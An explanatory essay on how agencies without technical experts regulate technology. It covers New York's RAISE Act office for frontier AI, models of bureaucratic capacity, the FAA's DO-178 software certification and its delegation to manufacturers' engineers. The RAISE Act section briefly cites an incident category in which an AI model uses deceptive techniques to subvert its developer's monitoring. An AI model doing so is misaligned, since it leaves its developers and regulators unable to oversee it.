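# How Agencies Without Technical Experts Learn to Regulate Technology, and What This Means for AI Oversight

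## Why do agencies without experts receive technical duties, and what would competence look like?

Governments regulate technology mostly through agencies, permanent bodies of officials that turn general laws into detailed rules and check whether firms follow them. Some agencies have a technical mandate, which is a legal duty to write, apply or enforce rules whose content depends on specialist knowledge of a technology. Legislatures often give these mandates to agencies that employ few or no such specialists. For example, aviation officials have had to assess flight software, and departments that issue driving licences have had to deal with self-driving cars.

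AI has led to more such mandates. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The state assigned oversight of these companies to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office's first full-time hire was a technology lawyer, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

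### From a statute to a compliance decision

A technical mandate reaches a firm in three steps, each of which requires different knowledge. The legislature writes a statute that sets out who must do what and who may punish violations. The agency then writes rules that specify what the statute's general terms require. Finally, an official decides whether a particular firm and product comply.

For example, the final text of the New York law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Setting these thresholds took little technical knowledge beyond the belief that the amount of computation roughly tracks the danger. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes in detail how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what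 it does to reduce the risk.

The Act does not define a good threshold or specify how much detail is enough. The office may adopt rules to implement the law. To write one on either point, an official would need to know which tests reveal a dangerous capability, how often those tests miss it, and what careful developers already do.

Deciding whether a developer has complied is harder still. The state's attorney general may sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. To prove the breach, somebody must read the developer's test results and recognise that they don't support its conclusions. Incident reports also require technical judgment. One type of "critical safety incident" occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way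 that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Applying that definition takes more than legal skill, because somebody must distinguish deception from ordinary error in a particular system and estimate how much the risk increased.

Other technical mandates require more of an agency. An aviation regulator must judge an aircraft design itself before approving it to carry passengers, whereas New York's office does not approve AI models. Large developers must file a statement with the office that covers their ownership, addresses and contacts.

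### Why legislatures pick an agency that already exists

An existing agency already has lawyers, inspectors, hearing procedures and experience keeping firms' secrets. New York's office may fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement, but only after notice and a hearing, and a department that already disciplines banks knows how to hold one. Similarly, state officials said the choice built on the department's experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025). The department also enforces cybersecurity requirements on financial institutions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

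Bednar (2023) argues more generally, in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, that Congress and presidents give new programmes to existing agencies to use capacity they already have, because ability at one task carries over to another. For AI, skill at running hearings or guarding confidential files carries over quite well, but skill at reading a bank's balance sheet mostly doesn't.

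Existing offices and computer systems also influence which agency receives a technical duty. A motor vehicle department has offices all over its state and already registers every car, so a legislature that wants permits for driverless cars doesn't need to create new offices or a new database. Narayan argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use.

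Speed and cost also favor existing agencies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, a little over nine months before it takes effect, and the office had opened registration by mid-November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A free-standing agency would have needed its own head, budget and personnel system in the same months. New York charges the office's running costs to large developers in proportionate shares, which keeps them off the state's general budget. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsors presented the fee-funded office as an advantage over California's law.

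The last reason is political bargaining. When Governor Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's December account described a yearly independent audit, with a summary sent to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The final text requires no such audit, and developers send their reports to the office in Financial Services. In such a deal, negotiators decide how strict the law will be and who will run it, but nothing forces them to consider who understands the technology.

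### What theory says about weak agencies

When a legislature gives power to an agency, political scientists call it "delegation". (In regulatory practice the word has a narrower meaning, discussed below.) Most older models of delegation assume that an agency can bring about whatever outcome it chooses. Huber and McCarty drop that assumption in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) and find that standard results of the theory then fail.

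Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, sets out a version of the model. Policy is a point on a line. A legislature, a president and an agency each have a preferred point and suffer a loss equal to the squared distance between it and the outcome. The legislature passes a law that sets a permitted range on the line, and the president signs or vetoes it. The agency then aims at some point *a*, but the outcome is *a* − ω, where ω is a random error that averages zero and can be as large as Ω in either direction. Ω measures incapacity, so a skilled agency has a small Ω and lands near where it aimed.

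One problem as Ω grows is waste. The agency's errors add Ω²/6 to everyone's expected loss, whatever it aims at, so doubling the possible error quadruples this added loss.

The other is less obvious and concerns obedience. The legislature can see the outcome but not what the agency aimed for. If the outcome falls outside the permitted range, the agency is caught with probability γ and incurs a penalty δ. An unskilled agency may miss the permitted range when aiming for it, or land in it by luck when aiming elsewhere. Punishment then depends only loosely on effort, so the agency gains less by trying to comply. If the expected penalty γδ is small relative to the possible errors, a law can move the agency's aim at most γδ/(θΩ) from the agency's preferred point. Here θ is twice the probability that the agency's outcome stands, instead of the president or the legislature getting their way by other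 means. If Ω doubles, this maximum distance halves.

Legislators who foresee this must give a weak agency more leeway, which makes a new law worth less to them, so they pass fewer laws. Huber and McCarty also describe a trap in which politicians have little incentive to reform a bureaucracy with low capacity.

This seems to predict that legislatures would avoid giving hard jobs to weak agencies, yet they do it regularly. One possible explanation is that everyone in the model knows Ω, whereas real legislators can hardly know how large an agency's errors will be with a technology nobody has regulated before. Another is that writing a law is much easier than hiring people to carry it out. *Bureaucratic quality and the gap between implementation burden and administrative capacities* brings together research on "bureaucratic overload", in which legislatures add duties until authorities have too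 few resources to fulfill them.

The chapter's examples of low capacity are corruption, subordinates who ignore instructions and officials who fail to show up. A motor vehicle department that faces its first driverless car may have none of these problems. It can run its ordinary licensing tests very well, with a small Ω for that job and a huge one for the new job. The model's warning therefore applies to particular tasks, not to the agency as a whole. Capacity can also change, since officials who care about policy may invest in expertise when they have discretion to use it, as Gailmard and Patty argue in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007).

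### Four tests of competence

If capacity depends on the task, a definition of competence has to name the tasks. A technical mandate involves four, and an agency is competent to the extent that it can do all of them.

A competent agency must write requirements that separate safe products from unsafe ones. A rule that a car must stop from a given speed within a given distance does this for brakes, because a car with bad brakes fails it. New York's 10^26 threshold instead sorts models by how much computation was used to train them, so it can cover a harmless large model and miss a dangerous smaller one. That may be a sensible way to decide who must report, but it would be a poor safety requirement.

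A competent agency must judge a firm's evidence independently. In New York, large AI developers will publish summaries of their own risk assessments. A competent official can identify missing results in these summaries, ask for the data behind a claim, and repeat a test or find someone who can. An official without these skills can only confirm that a summary exists, which leaves the judgement to the developer.

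A competent agency must notice failures and act on them. Under New York's RAISE Act, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the office must review those reports. The agency should also do the harder work of connecting minor reports that share a cause and recognizing signs of incidents that no firm has reported. Because the attorney general enforces the main penalties in New York, the office must pass on what it finds in a form the attorney general's staff can use.

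Finally, a competent agency must keep these abilities when staff or governments change. In 2019 the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that looks after public land, announced that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado. Many employees retired or found other jobs, and Bednar reports that the headquarters lost 34% of its staff with more than 25 years' experience. The agency's legal powers had not changed, but those who remained told reporters that it now struggled to weigh proposals. *The politicization of federal leadership*, by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, reports that the career ranks of the Senior Executive Service, the federal government's top managers, have recently shrunk by 30%. The Partnership's *Expertise replaced* finds that environmental, health and science agencies lost career leaders at disproportionately high rates.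 In testimony to Congress, Resh (2025) named both institutional continuity and professional expertise as sources of the government's capacity.

### Why headcounts and degrees are poor substitutes

Workforce size is a poor substitute for the four tests. Bednar compares the Federal Communications Commission, which manages the radio spectrum with about 1,500 employees, with the Postal Service, which has 330,000 mail carriers. Neither could do the other's job. Surveys that ask federal executives how skilled other agencies are have a different weakness, because politics, recent events and turf wars influence the answers.

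Bednar's alternative uses 190 million federal personnel records to score 261 agencies on the education, length of service, salaries and other characteristics of officials whose jobs involve making policy. The scores predict how long an agency takes to finish a rule, which supports their validity. But findings about capacity depend on how it is measured. Agencies with more structural independence have more capacity on Bednar's measure, while survey-based research has cast doubt on that link. Even these scores are too general for a technical mandate, because the education indicator is the share of policy staff with a college degree in any subject.

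*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranks federal agencies on expertise by the share of their employees with a doctorate, as part of a search for case studies that could inform AI regulation. The Federal Reserve is at the 99th percentile, the Environmental Protection Agency at the 96th and the Securities and Exchange Commission at the 73rd. But a doctorate in economics, which much of the Federal Reserve's research staff has, is no help with flight software. The ranking has no expertise figure for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Food and Drug Administration, and it leaves out state motor vehicle and insurance departments because it covers only federal agencies. The paper cautions that a higher score does not prove greater expertise and offers the data for choosing cases, which seems the right use for it.

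### Two kinds of missing expertise

Counting degrees also fails to distinguish agencies that know nothing about the field from agencies that know the field but not the new technology in it.

When a motor vehicle department receives a mandate over driverless cars, its staff know licences, titles and registration records, but may include nobody who has worked on vehicle engineering or the software that steers the cars. The department must learn what the product is, how it fails and what good evidence about it looks like, without an in-house expert to ask.

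The FAA was better placed when software moved into aircraft controls. Its engineers knew what an aircraft must do to stay in the air and had a long record of accidents to learn from, but they had no way to tell whether a program would work as intended. Insurance actuaries, who estimate future claims, face a similar problem with machine learning. They know what makes a price adequate but may be unable to follow a model that adds up thousands of small decision trees. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, an essay by John Nay and Troy Paredes, argues that agencies today are commonly in this position, with plenty of knowledge of finance, medicines or energy but too few AI engineers on staff. The diagnosis is plausible, although Nay and Paredes have an interest in it, since both work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and want regulators to make more room for AI.

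The field experts start ahead, but their experience can lead them to mistake the new technology for a variant of the old one and test it in the old way. A department with no specialists, by contrast, usually knows that it doesn't understand the technology.

### Ways of gaining competence, and the risk of capture

Agencies have found several ways to get the knowledge they lack:

- An agency can accept a consensus standard, a technical document that a committee of industry, government and other experts has agreed on, as a way to comply.
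- Under delegation, in the regulatory sense, approved people make compliance findings for the agency, and these people are often the regulated firm's own employees.
- In pooled review, several agencies share one team of specialists and its reports, while each keeps its own legal decision.
- An expert panel is a standing body of outside specialists that advises an agency or makes technical findings for it.
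- A third-party laboratory, which is neither the maker nor the regulator, tests products against set requirements.
- Hiring builds in-house expertise, the specialist knowledge that an agency's own employees hold.
- Secondment brings in an employee of another organisation on a temporary posting, after which the person normally goes back.

Most of these bring the agency closer to the industry, because much of the knowledge is there. That raises the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests or adopt the outlook of those it regulates. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who cannot judge a firm's evidence have to take somebody's word for it, and the firm's engineers are usually the people most ready to explain. After some years, the officials may see the product much as the firm does.

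Outsiders have trouble telling a captured agency from an ignorant one, since both tend to accept what firms propose. Hiring more specialists should help an ignorant agency but may do little for a captured one, particularly if the specialists come from the firms it regulates and expect to return to them.

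## How did the FAA learn to certify aircraft software?

Manufacturers began putting software into aircraft in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, regulators needed guidance that would help them confirm the software was airworthy and that industry would accept (Aviation Today, 2005). The FAA's airworthiness rules barely mentioned software at the time.

The rules did set a demanding target for aircraft systems in general. A "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

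*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) shows where a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour could come from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in 10 ways, then each kind of failure must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for us to expect none in the fleet's lifetime.

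Engineers can work towards a target failure rate for physical parts by measuring how often each part fails and adding backups that fail independently. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause trouble only when particular inputs trigger them.

### Why testing could not settle the question

The simplest way to estimate how often software fails is to run it for a long time and count the failures. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, or roughly 3/T.

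Showing a failure rate below one per billion hours therefore requires about three billion hours of testing, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. A thousand rigs would still need 340 years, and strictly speaking, any change to the software would mean starting the test again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see software fail. Their example has a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a 10-hour flight, ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. The average wait for a single failure would be 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000.

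They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to track how a program improves as its programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. But the trend implied that programmers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the target. For the six programs in the experiment, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

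Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, since programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing enough to rule out shared errors would take as long as testing the whole system.

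Testing can be practical for systems that rarely receive input. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a month could pass the test in 16 days if each trial took a tenth of a second. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so this doesn't help them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who merely follows a standard in that case may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that science can justify only relatively modest claims. The FAA therefore needed another kind of evidence for flight controls.

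### A committee writes the missing guidance

The FAA settled on using a record of how developers had specified, written and checked the software as evidence. It worked out the details with help from RTCA, a nonprofit association of government and industry aviation bodies, which set up a committee on digital avionics software in May 1980. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, had its own document ready by October but held it back so that the two could agree on common guidelines. RTCA published the result, DO-178, in January 1982, according to the history in its *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), the third version of the document.

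RTCA is not a government agency, so DO-178 had no legal force until the FAA recognised it. The FAA did so in September 1982 with a one-page advisory circular, telling applicants that they could use DO-178 "as a means, but not the only means" of getting approval. A manufacturer could follow the document or try to persuade the agency that another method was as good. The FAA also reserved the right to publish its own guidance on how critical particular functions were, which would take precedence over RTCA's.

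*Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a Boeing presentation, describes the first version of DO-178 as a set of best practices with no specific objectives and no guidance on how to succeed. Its users soon agreed that it needed revision. DO-178A added rigorous requirements for process and documentation, but many new companies were entering the business without knowing how to meet them. Projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other, and interpretations varied widely by region.

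In early 1989 the FAA formally asked RTCA for another revision. The committee's instructions were to support "objective compliance demonstration" and to consider field experience and recent research. The result, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite.

| Version | Published | FAA recognition | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | January 1982 | September 1982 | Collected good practice, with three tiers of criticality |
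| DO-178A | March 1985 | August 1986 | Added requirements for process and documentation |
| DO-178B | December 1992 | January 1993 | Introduced five software levels and explicit objectives for each |
| DO-178C | December 2011 | July 2013 | Corrected errors, exposed hidden objectives and added supplements for newer techniques |

DO-178B's membership list has roughly 270 names, about 25 of them FAA staff. Most of the others worked for manufacturers and suppliers such as Boeing, Honeywell and Rockwell Collins, but there were also European regulators, airline and pilots' associations, and academics. A Boeing employee and a British regulator chaired the joint effort, and the FAA's Michael DeWalt was the American secretary. Finelli, who showed with Butler why testing could not establish the required failure rate, held one of the working-group posts. DO-178B accordingly states that building software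 to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

Writing the rules this way gave the FAA access to far more expertise than it employed, but it also gave industry a large say in how strict the rules would be. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that members of the DO-178C committee thought DO-178B already struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and wanted to update it "without raising the bar". They may have been right, but many of them came from firms that would have had to pay for stricter rules. Such committees are still led largely by people from industry. For a newer joint committee on aviation software, RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) lists chairs from Collins Aerospace and Belcan, a secretary from Boeing and one FAA representative.

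### Following one function through the standard

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown. They destroy the wing's lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels and lets the brakes grip. Suppose a supplier writes software to raise them automatically. (The example is simplified.)

The manufacturer's engineers start with a safety assessment of the whole system. If the spoilers stay down after landing, the aircraft needs a longer runway. If they rise just before touchdown, it could fall out of the air. The most severe failure to which a piece of software could contribute determines its level, so this software belongs to Level A. An independent device that blocks the spoilers in flight might justify a lower level. Rushby gives the number of DO-178B objectives at each level:

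| Level | Worst failure the software could contribute to | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 65 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 57 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin or inconvenience | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

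Under DO-178B, an objective is something the developer must achieve and provide evidence for, such as code that matches its design. The developer can mostly choose the method.

The supplier then writes requirements in layers. A high-level requirement might be that the panels rise only if the pilot has armed them, the wheels carry the aircraft's weight and the throttles are at idle. Low-level requirements add the detail a programmer needs, like how much weight is enough and how often to read the sensors. Traceability means anyone can follow each requirement to its code and tests, and back. Code that matches no requirement may do something nobody intended, so the supplier must explain or remove it.

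Some requirements arise during design. A programmer may decide, for instance, to ignore any wheel signal shorter than a fifth of a second because sensors are noisy. DO-178B calls this a "derived" requirement. The safety engineers must review it because the delay could matter on a wet runway.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Level A demands a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, while the others stay fixed. The spoiler decision has three conditions, so four tests are enough:

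| Armed | Weight on wheels | Throttles at idle | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Comparing the first row with each of the others isolates one condition at a time. If the programmer forgot the throttle condition, the last test would raise the spoilers when they should stay down, exposing the mistake. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while this criterion can need as few as 11.

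Rushby notes that the criterion has other benefits that DO-178B doesn't spell out. Tests written from vague requirements will rarely reach every branch of the code, so the supplier has to write detailed requirements. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no test can reach.

For some objectives, DO-178B requires independence, meaning that the work must be checked by a suitable tool or by someone other than the person who did it. That person may well work for the same company. Outside scrutiny comes from the certification authority.

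### What FAA reviewers do

An FAA engineer can't reread every line of an airliner's software, so the agency developed a method for looking at part of it. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), also known as Order 8110.49, describes four reviews spread over a project:

- The planning review takes place before most of the work starts. The reviewer checks whether the supplier's plans would satisfy every relevant objective if its staff followed them, and whether the safety assessment supports the chosen level.
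- The development review comes when at least half of the requirements, design and code is typically ready.
- The verification review comes when at least half of the testing evidence is ready, and examines whether the tests really cover the requirements and the code.
- The final review covers the finished software, its remaining problem reports and a summary of how the supplier met the objectives.

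Reviewers rely mainly on sampling. At the development review of the spoiler software, an engineer might pick the weight-on-wheels requirement and trace it from the system description to the code. At the verification review, the same engineer could trace it on to the test results. If a link is missing, the engineer records a "finding", meaning a failure to meet an objective, and can ask what else is missing. A suggestion for improvement is an "observation", which the supplier may ignore.

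This is a practical form of the second test of competence, judging a firm's evidence independently. It works only if the reviewer can tell a good requirement from a bad one. In a study of reverse engineering that DeWalt and George Romanski wrote for the FAA, engineers on 13 projects with 250,000 lines of code found 77% of the reported problems by examining the material closely. They found the rest through formal tests and coverage measurements. The data came from Romanski's own company, which sells verification services, and the engineers were doing this work for the projects, not reviewing it for the FAA. Still, the study suggests that an official who merely confirmed that each document existed would miss most of the problems.

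The FAA can delegate software reviews to approved engineers, many of whom work for manufacturers. The depth of review has always varied with the software's level, its novelty and the supplier's experience. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) is much shorter than the order it replaced. It drops the four-stage scheme and bases the number of reviews, "if any", on factors like these. This flexibility lets skilled staff concentrate on what is risky, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the FAA has looked closely at a given system.

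### The people who made the guidance usable

The FAA has in-house software expertise at three levels. Engineers in its certification offices work on individual projects, and headquarters staff write policy and answer questions from the field. Above them, the agency created a small group of senior technical experts called National Resource Specialists, later renamed Chief Scientific and Technical Advisors. All the FAA's offices can draw on these few people for deep knowledge of a subject.

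DeWalt's career shows how much one specialist can contribute. After serving as secretary for DO-178B, DeWalt worked for a private certification firm and then returned to the FAA as chief adviser on aircraft computer software. When DO-178C arrived, DeWalt was one of nine contributors to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). This guide lists the changes section by section and rates how much each one alters an FAA engineer's work, from "limited" to "significant". Its first release came out in July 2013, ten days after the FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013) recognised DO-178C, so the agency's other engineers could use the specialists' knowledge straight away. Relying on a small group of specialists is risky, however, because they take a long time to replace.

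Order 8110.49 grew in a similar way. Between 1998 and 2002 the FAA issued notices on difficult questions, such as how to treat software that airlines can modify themselves, or a change to an old system. The 2003 order combined 11 of these notices and revised the policy based on what reviewers had learned. In this respect the FAA did well on the last test of competence, because a new engineer could read how earlier ones had handled a problem.

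A foreign regulator could undo this consistency by interpreting DO-178B differently. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST) brought together software specialists from several countries' regulators to agree on common positions, which they published as papers. The committee that wrote DO-178C had instructions to coordinate with CAST, and one aim of the revision was to incorporate material from CAST papers. European regulators recognise EUROCAE's equivalent of each version of DO-178. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises the current one.

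NASA supplied research, including Butler and Finelli's work, that a regulator would struggle to sustain on its own. Not all of this cooperation succeeded. In 2000 specialists from NASA, Boeing and other organisations started a handbook on object-oriented programming, which builds software from reusable components and which DO-178B did not cover. Work on the handbook stopped in 2005. The DO-178C working group that took up the subject made little progress and, by Elliott's account, was a "problem child" after two years. It recovered only when new people abandoned the handbook and rebuilt the guidance on type theory, a branch of computer science that describes which values a program may use where.

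### Does the standard check safety, or only process?

Critics object that DO-178 checks whether a developer followed a careful process, and that a careful process can still produce a dangerous product. Rushby notes that the safety rules set tolerable failure rates, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic conditions, while DO-178B's objectives all concern correctness, meaning whether the code matches its requirements. Developers must meet more of these objectives for more critical software, and Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should imply a lower failure rate.

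Rushby, building on work by Littlewood and others, answers that each objective gives a reason to believe the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. Let p be the probability that the software is imperfect, and q the probability that it fails on a given occasion if it is imperfect. The overall chance of failure is then at most p × q. Nuclear regulators assume that p is 1 and require enough testing to show that q is below about one in a thousand. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that q is 1, so all the assurance has to come from showing that p is small.

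By 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, so the approach appeared to work very well. But Rushby doubts that DO-178B delivers a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection. Several serious incidents had involved software with far fewer than a billion hours in service, which suggests a failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If ordinary flight and system testing brings q, the chance per hour that imperfect software fails, below one in a thousand, then DO-178B may only bring p, the chance that the software is imperfect, below about one in 10,000. This rough estimate implies that much of the safety record is due to things outside the standard.

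Rushby suggests that several features of aviation have helped. Investigators study every accident, and later guidance draws on what they learn. Aircraft designs change slowly, so a committee can keep up even if it takes years to agree. The firms are few, experienced and generally committed to safety. Some of these advantages were weakening by 2011, as manufacturers moved software work to companies without the same traditions and supervised them less closely.

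Incident reports and anecdotes indicate that essentially all flight software failures come from bad requirements rather than programming errors. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The code did what its requirements specified. Similarly, a supplier could satisfy every objective for the spoiler software and still have a dangerous product if the original definition of "on the ground" was wrong.

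Defenders can fairly reply that DO-178 was never meant to settle that question. Other guidelines cover the safety assessment and the system requirements, and the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines because many hazards arise when systems interact. But Rushby finds the weakness at the boundary between those guidelines and DO-178, in the step from system requirements to software requirements. Adding objectives for code would do little to fix it. More expert attention to requirements might help, and Rushby recommends mathematical tools that search them for unsafe cases.

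DO-178B is also costly to follow because developers must prove that they carried out each activity and corrected it where necessary, down to archived checklists, as the practitioner Leslie Johnson describes. A firm with a better method may propose it instead, but must show that the method serves the "intent" of the objective it replaces, and DO-178B rarely states that intent. The DO-178C committee planned to write down the reasons for each objective early on, but finished them too late to help with the debates over the main text. The reasons appeared in a companion document, and they still fall short of the full argument Rushby wanted, from the objectives to the claim that the aircraft is safe.

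One alternative to a shared standard is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would make that argument explicit and fit each product better. But it is harder for the regulator, who must judge a new argument each time instead of checking evidence against a fixed list. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. For an agency with few specialists, a shared standard at least provides a solid minimum.

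### Machine learning

Machine learning undermines the part of the standard that works best. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples. If one has to recognise a runway in a camera image, the manufacturer can write that high-level requirement, but nobody can break it down into low-level requirements for each number, so traceability stops near the top. Coverage measurements also become nearly meaningless. A typical network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a few tests can exercise all the code and reveal almost nothing about which runways the network will miss. Relying on testing alone brings back the 3/T problem.

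The FAA's published position on AI is still at an early stage. Its 2024 roadmap for assuring the safety of AI separates systems that stop learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service. The agency favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first and plans to rely on industry consensus standards. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE has been working on such a standard since 2019. When the roadmap appeared, standards for machine learning were roughly where those for digital avionics had been in 1980, with committees drafting and no accepted document.

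RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists DO-178C as the current version, with technology supplements for model-based development, object-oriented software and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. None of them is for machine learning. Pothon explains that the committee designed the supplements so that others could be added without changing the main text, so one for machine learning may be possible. Until the FAA recognises a general method, a manufacturer can propose its own, and the agency may have to write guidance for that one project. Its specialists then have to judge the method as well as the evidence, which is harder than applying DO-178.

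## What happens when a regulator lets industry employees do the checking?

The FAA's software reviewers sample a supplier's records, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking on a new airliner, acting for the FAA. This practice, called delegation, is much older than aircraft software. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) traces it to the 1920s, when Congress first authorised it. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees it had approved, and current law contains a similar power.

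Legal responsibility stays with the FAA. To sell a new airliner, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets every applicable rule, and the FAA must find that it does. Delegates may make many of those findings, but the FAA issues the certificate.

### Designated Engineering Representatives

For decades the FAA's main delegates were Designated Engineering Representatives (DERs), who were typically senior engineers with 15 to 20 years' experience. The manufacturer paid their salaries and usually nominated them. An FAA regional director appointed them after checking their qualifications, experience and personal suitability. They worked under FAA supervision and had to follow the same instructions and interpretations of the rules as FAA employees.

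For the ground-spoiler software described earlier, the supplier's engineers would write the tests and analyses. A DER who knew the system from daily work would review them against the regulations and approve them on the FAA's behalf. The agency's engineers could then accept that approval or look further.

*Type Certification and Rule Making*, a 1980 report by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, lists the decisions that the FAA did not leave to industry employees. The FAA decided which rules applied to the aircraft and which analytical methods the company could use. It also approved every test proposal and every analysis of possible faults, witnessed the major tests and did the major flight testing.

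### The 1980 review

The government had asked for the committee's study after a DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people. The committee noted that the FAA team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 professionals, most of whom had other duties as well, while Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its 767 at the peak. Lockheed estimated that certifying one wide-body aircraft required submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports. The committee found that in most cases FAA staff gave this material only a cursory review.

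The committee also judged from discussions with both groups that industry engineers were more competent and more up to date than the FAA's. It could point to some causes. The office that oversaw Douglas and Lockheed had operated for nearly a year without a chief engineer and had other vacancies. Nine months after the Chicago crash, engineers in the FAA's other main airliner office had received no formal briefing on its technical lessons. The FAA had once employed recognised authorities, including two who wrote one of the first books on flutter, a dangerous vibration in aircraft structures.

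The committee accepted that the FAA would know less than the manufacturer about details, but was concerned that the agency spent its effort on details and gave too little attention to basic design concepts early on. It recommended a central engineering group of outstanding specialists who would review each design at a few key points. It also recommended keeping the DERs, whom it called "indispensable".

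### The 1993 audit

*Aircraft Certification* (1993), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, concluded that the FAA had not fundamentally changed its approach by the early 1990s. The auditors compared the numbers of FAA staff and DERs over time and examined training and experience at the two offices that certified large airliners, in Seattle and Los Angeles. They also drew on the FAA's internal reviews and on interviews with FAA and company officials.

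Mead (1993) reported to Congress in *Aircraft Certification* that the number of DERs working on new airliners rose from 299 to 1,287 between 1980 and 1992, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots rose from 89 to 117. Each FAA employee had about 11 DERs to oversee, up from about three.

The audit's best-known finding, that the FAA delegated up to 95% of certification work, draws on an internal FAA study of the Boeing 747-400, which the agency certified in 1989. FAA staff estimated that the share was 70 to 75% in the early 1980s. These figures weight all activities equally, so which activities the FAA gave up matters more. GAO found that FAA staff no longer approved test plans or analyses of hypothetical failures, although the agency had reserved those approvals for itself in 1980.

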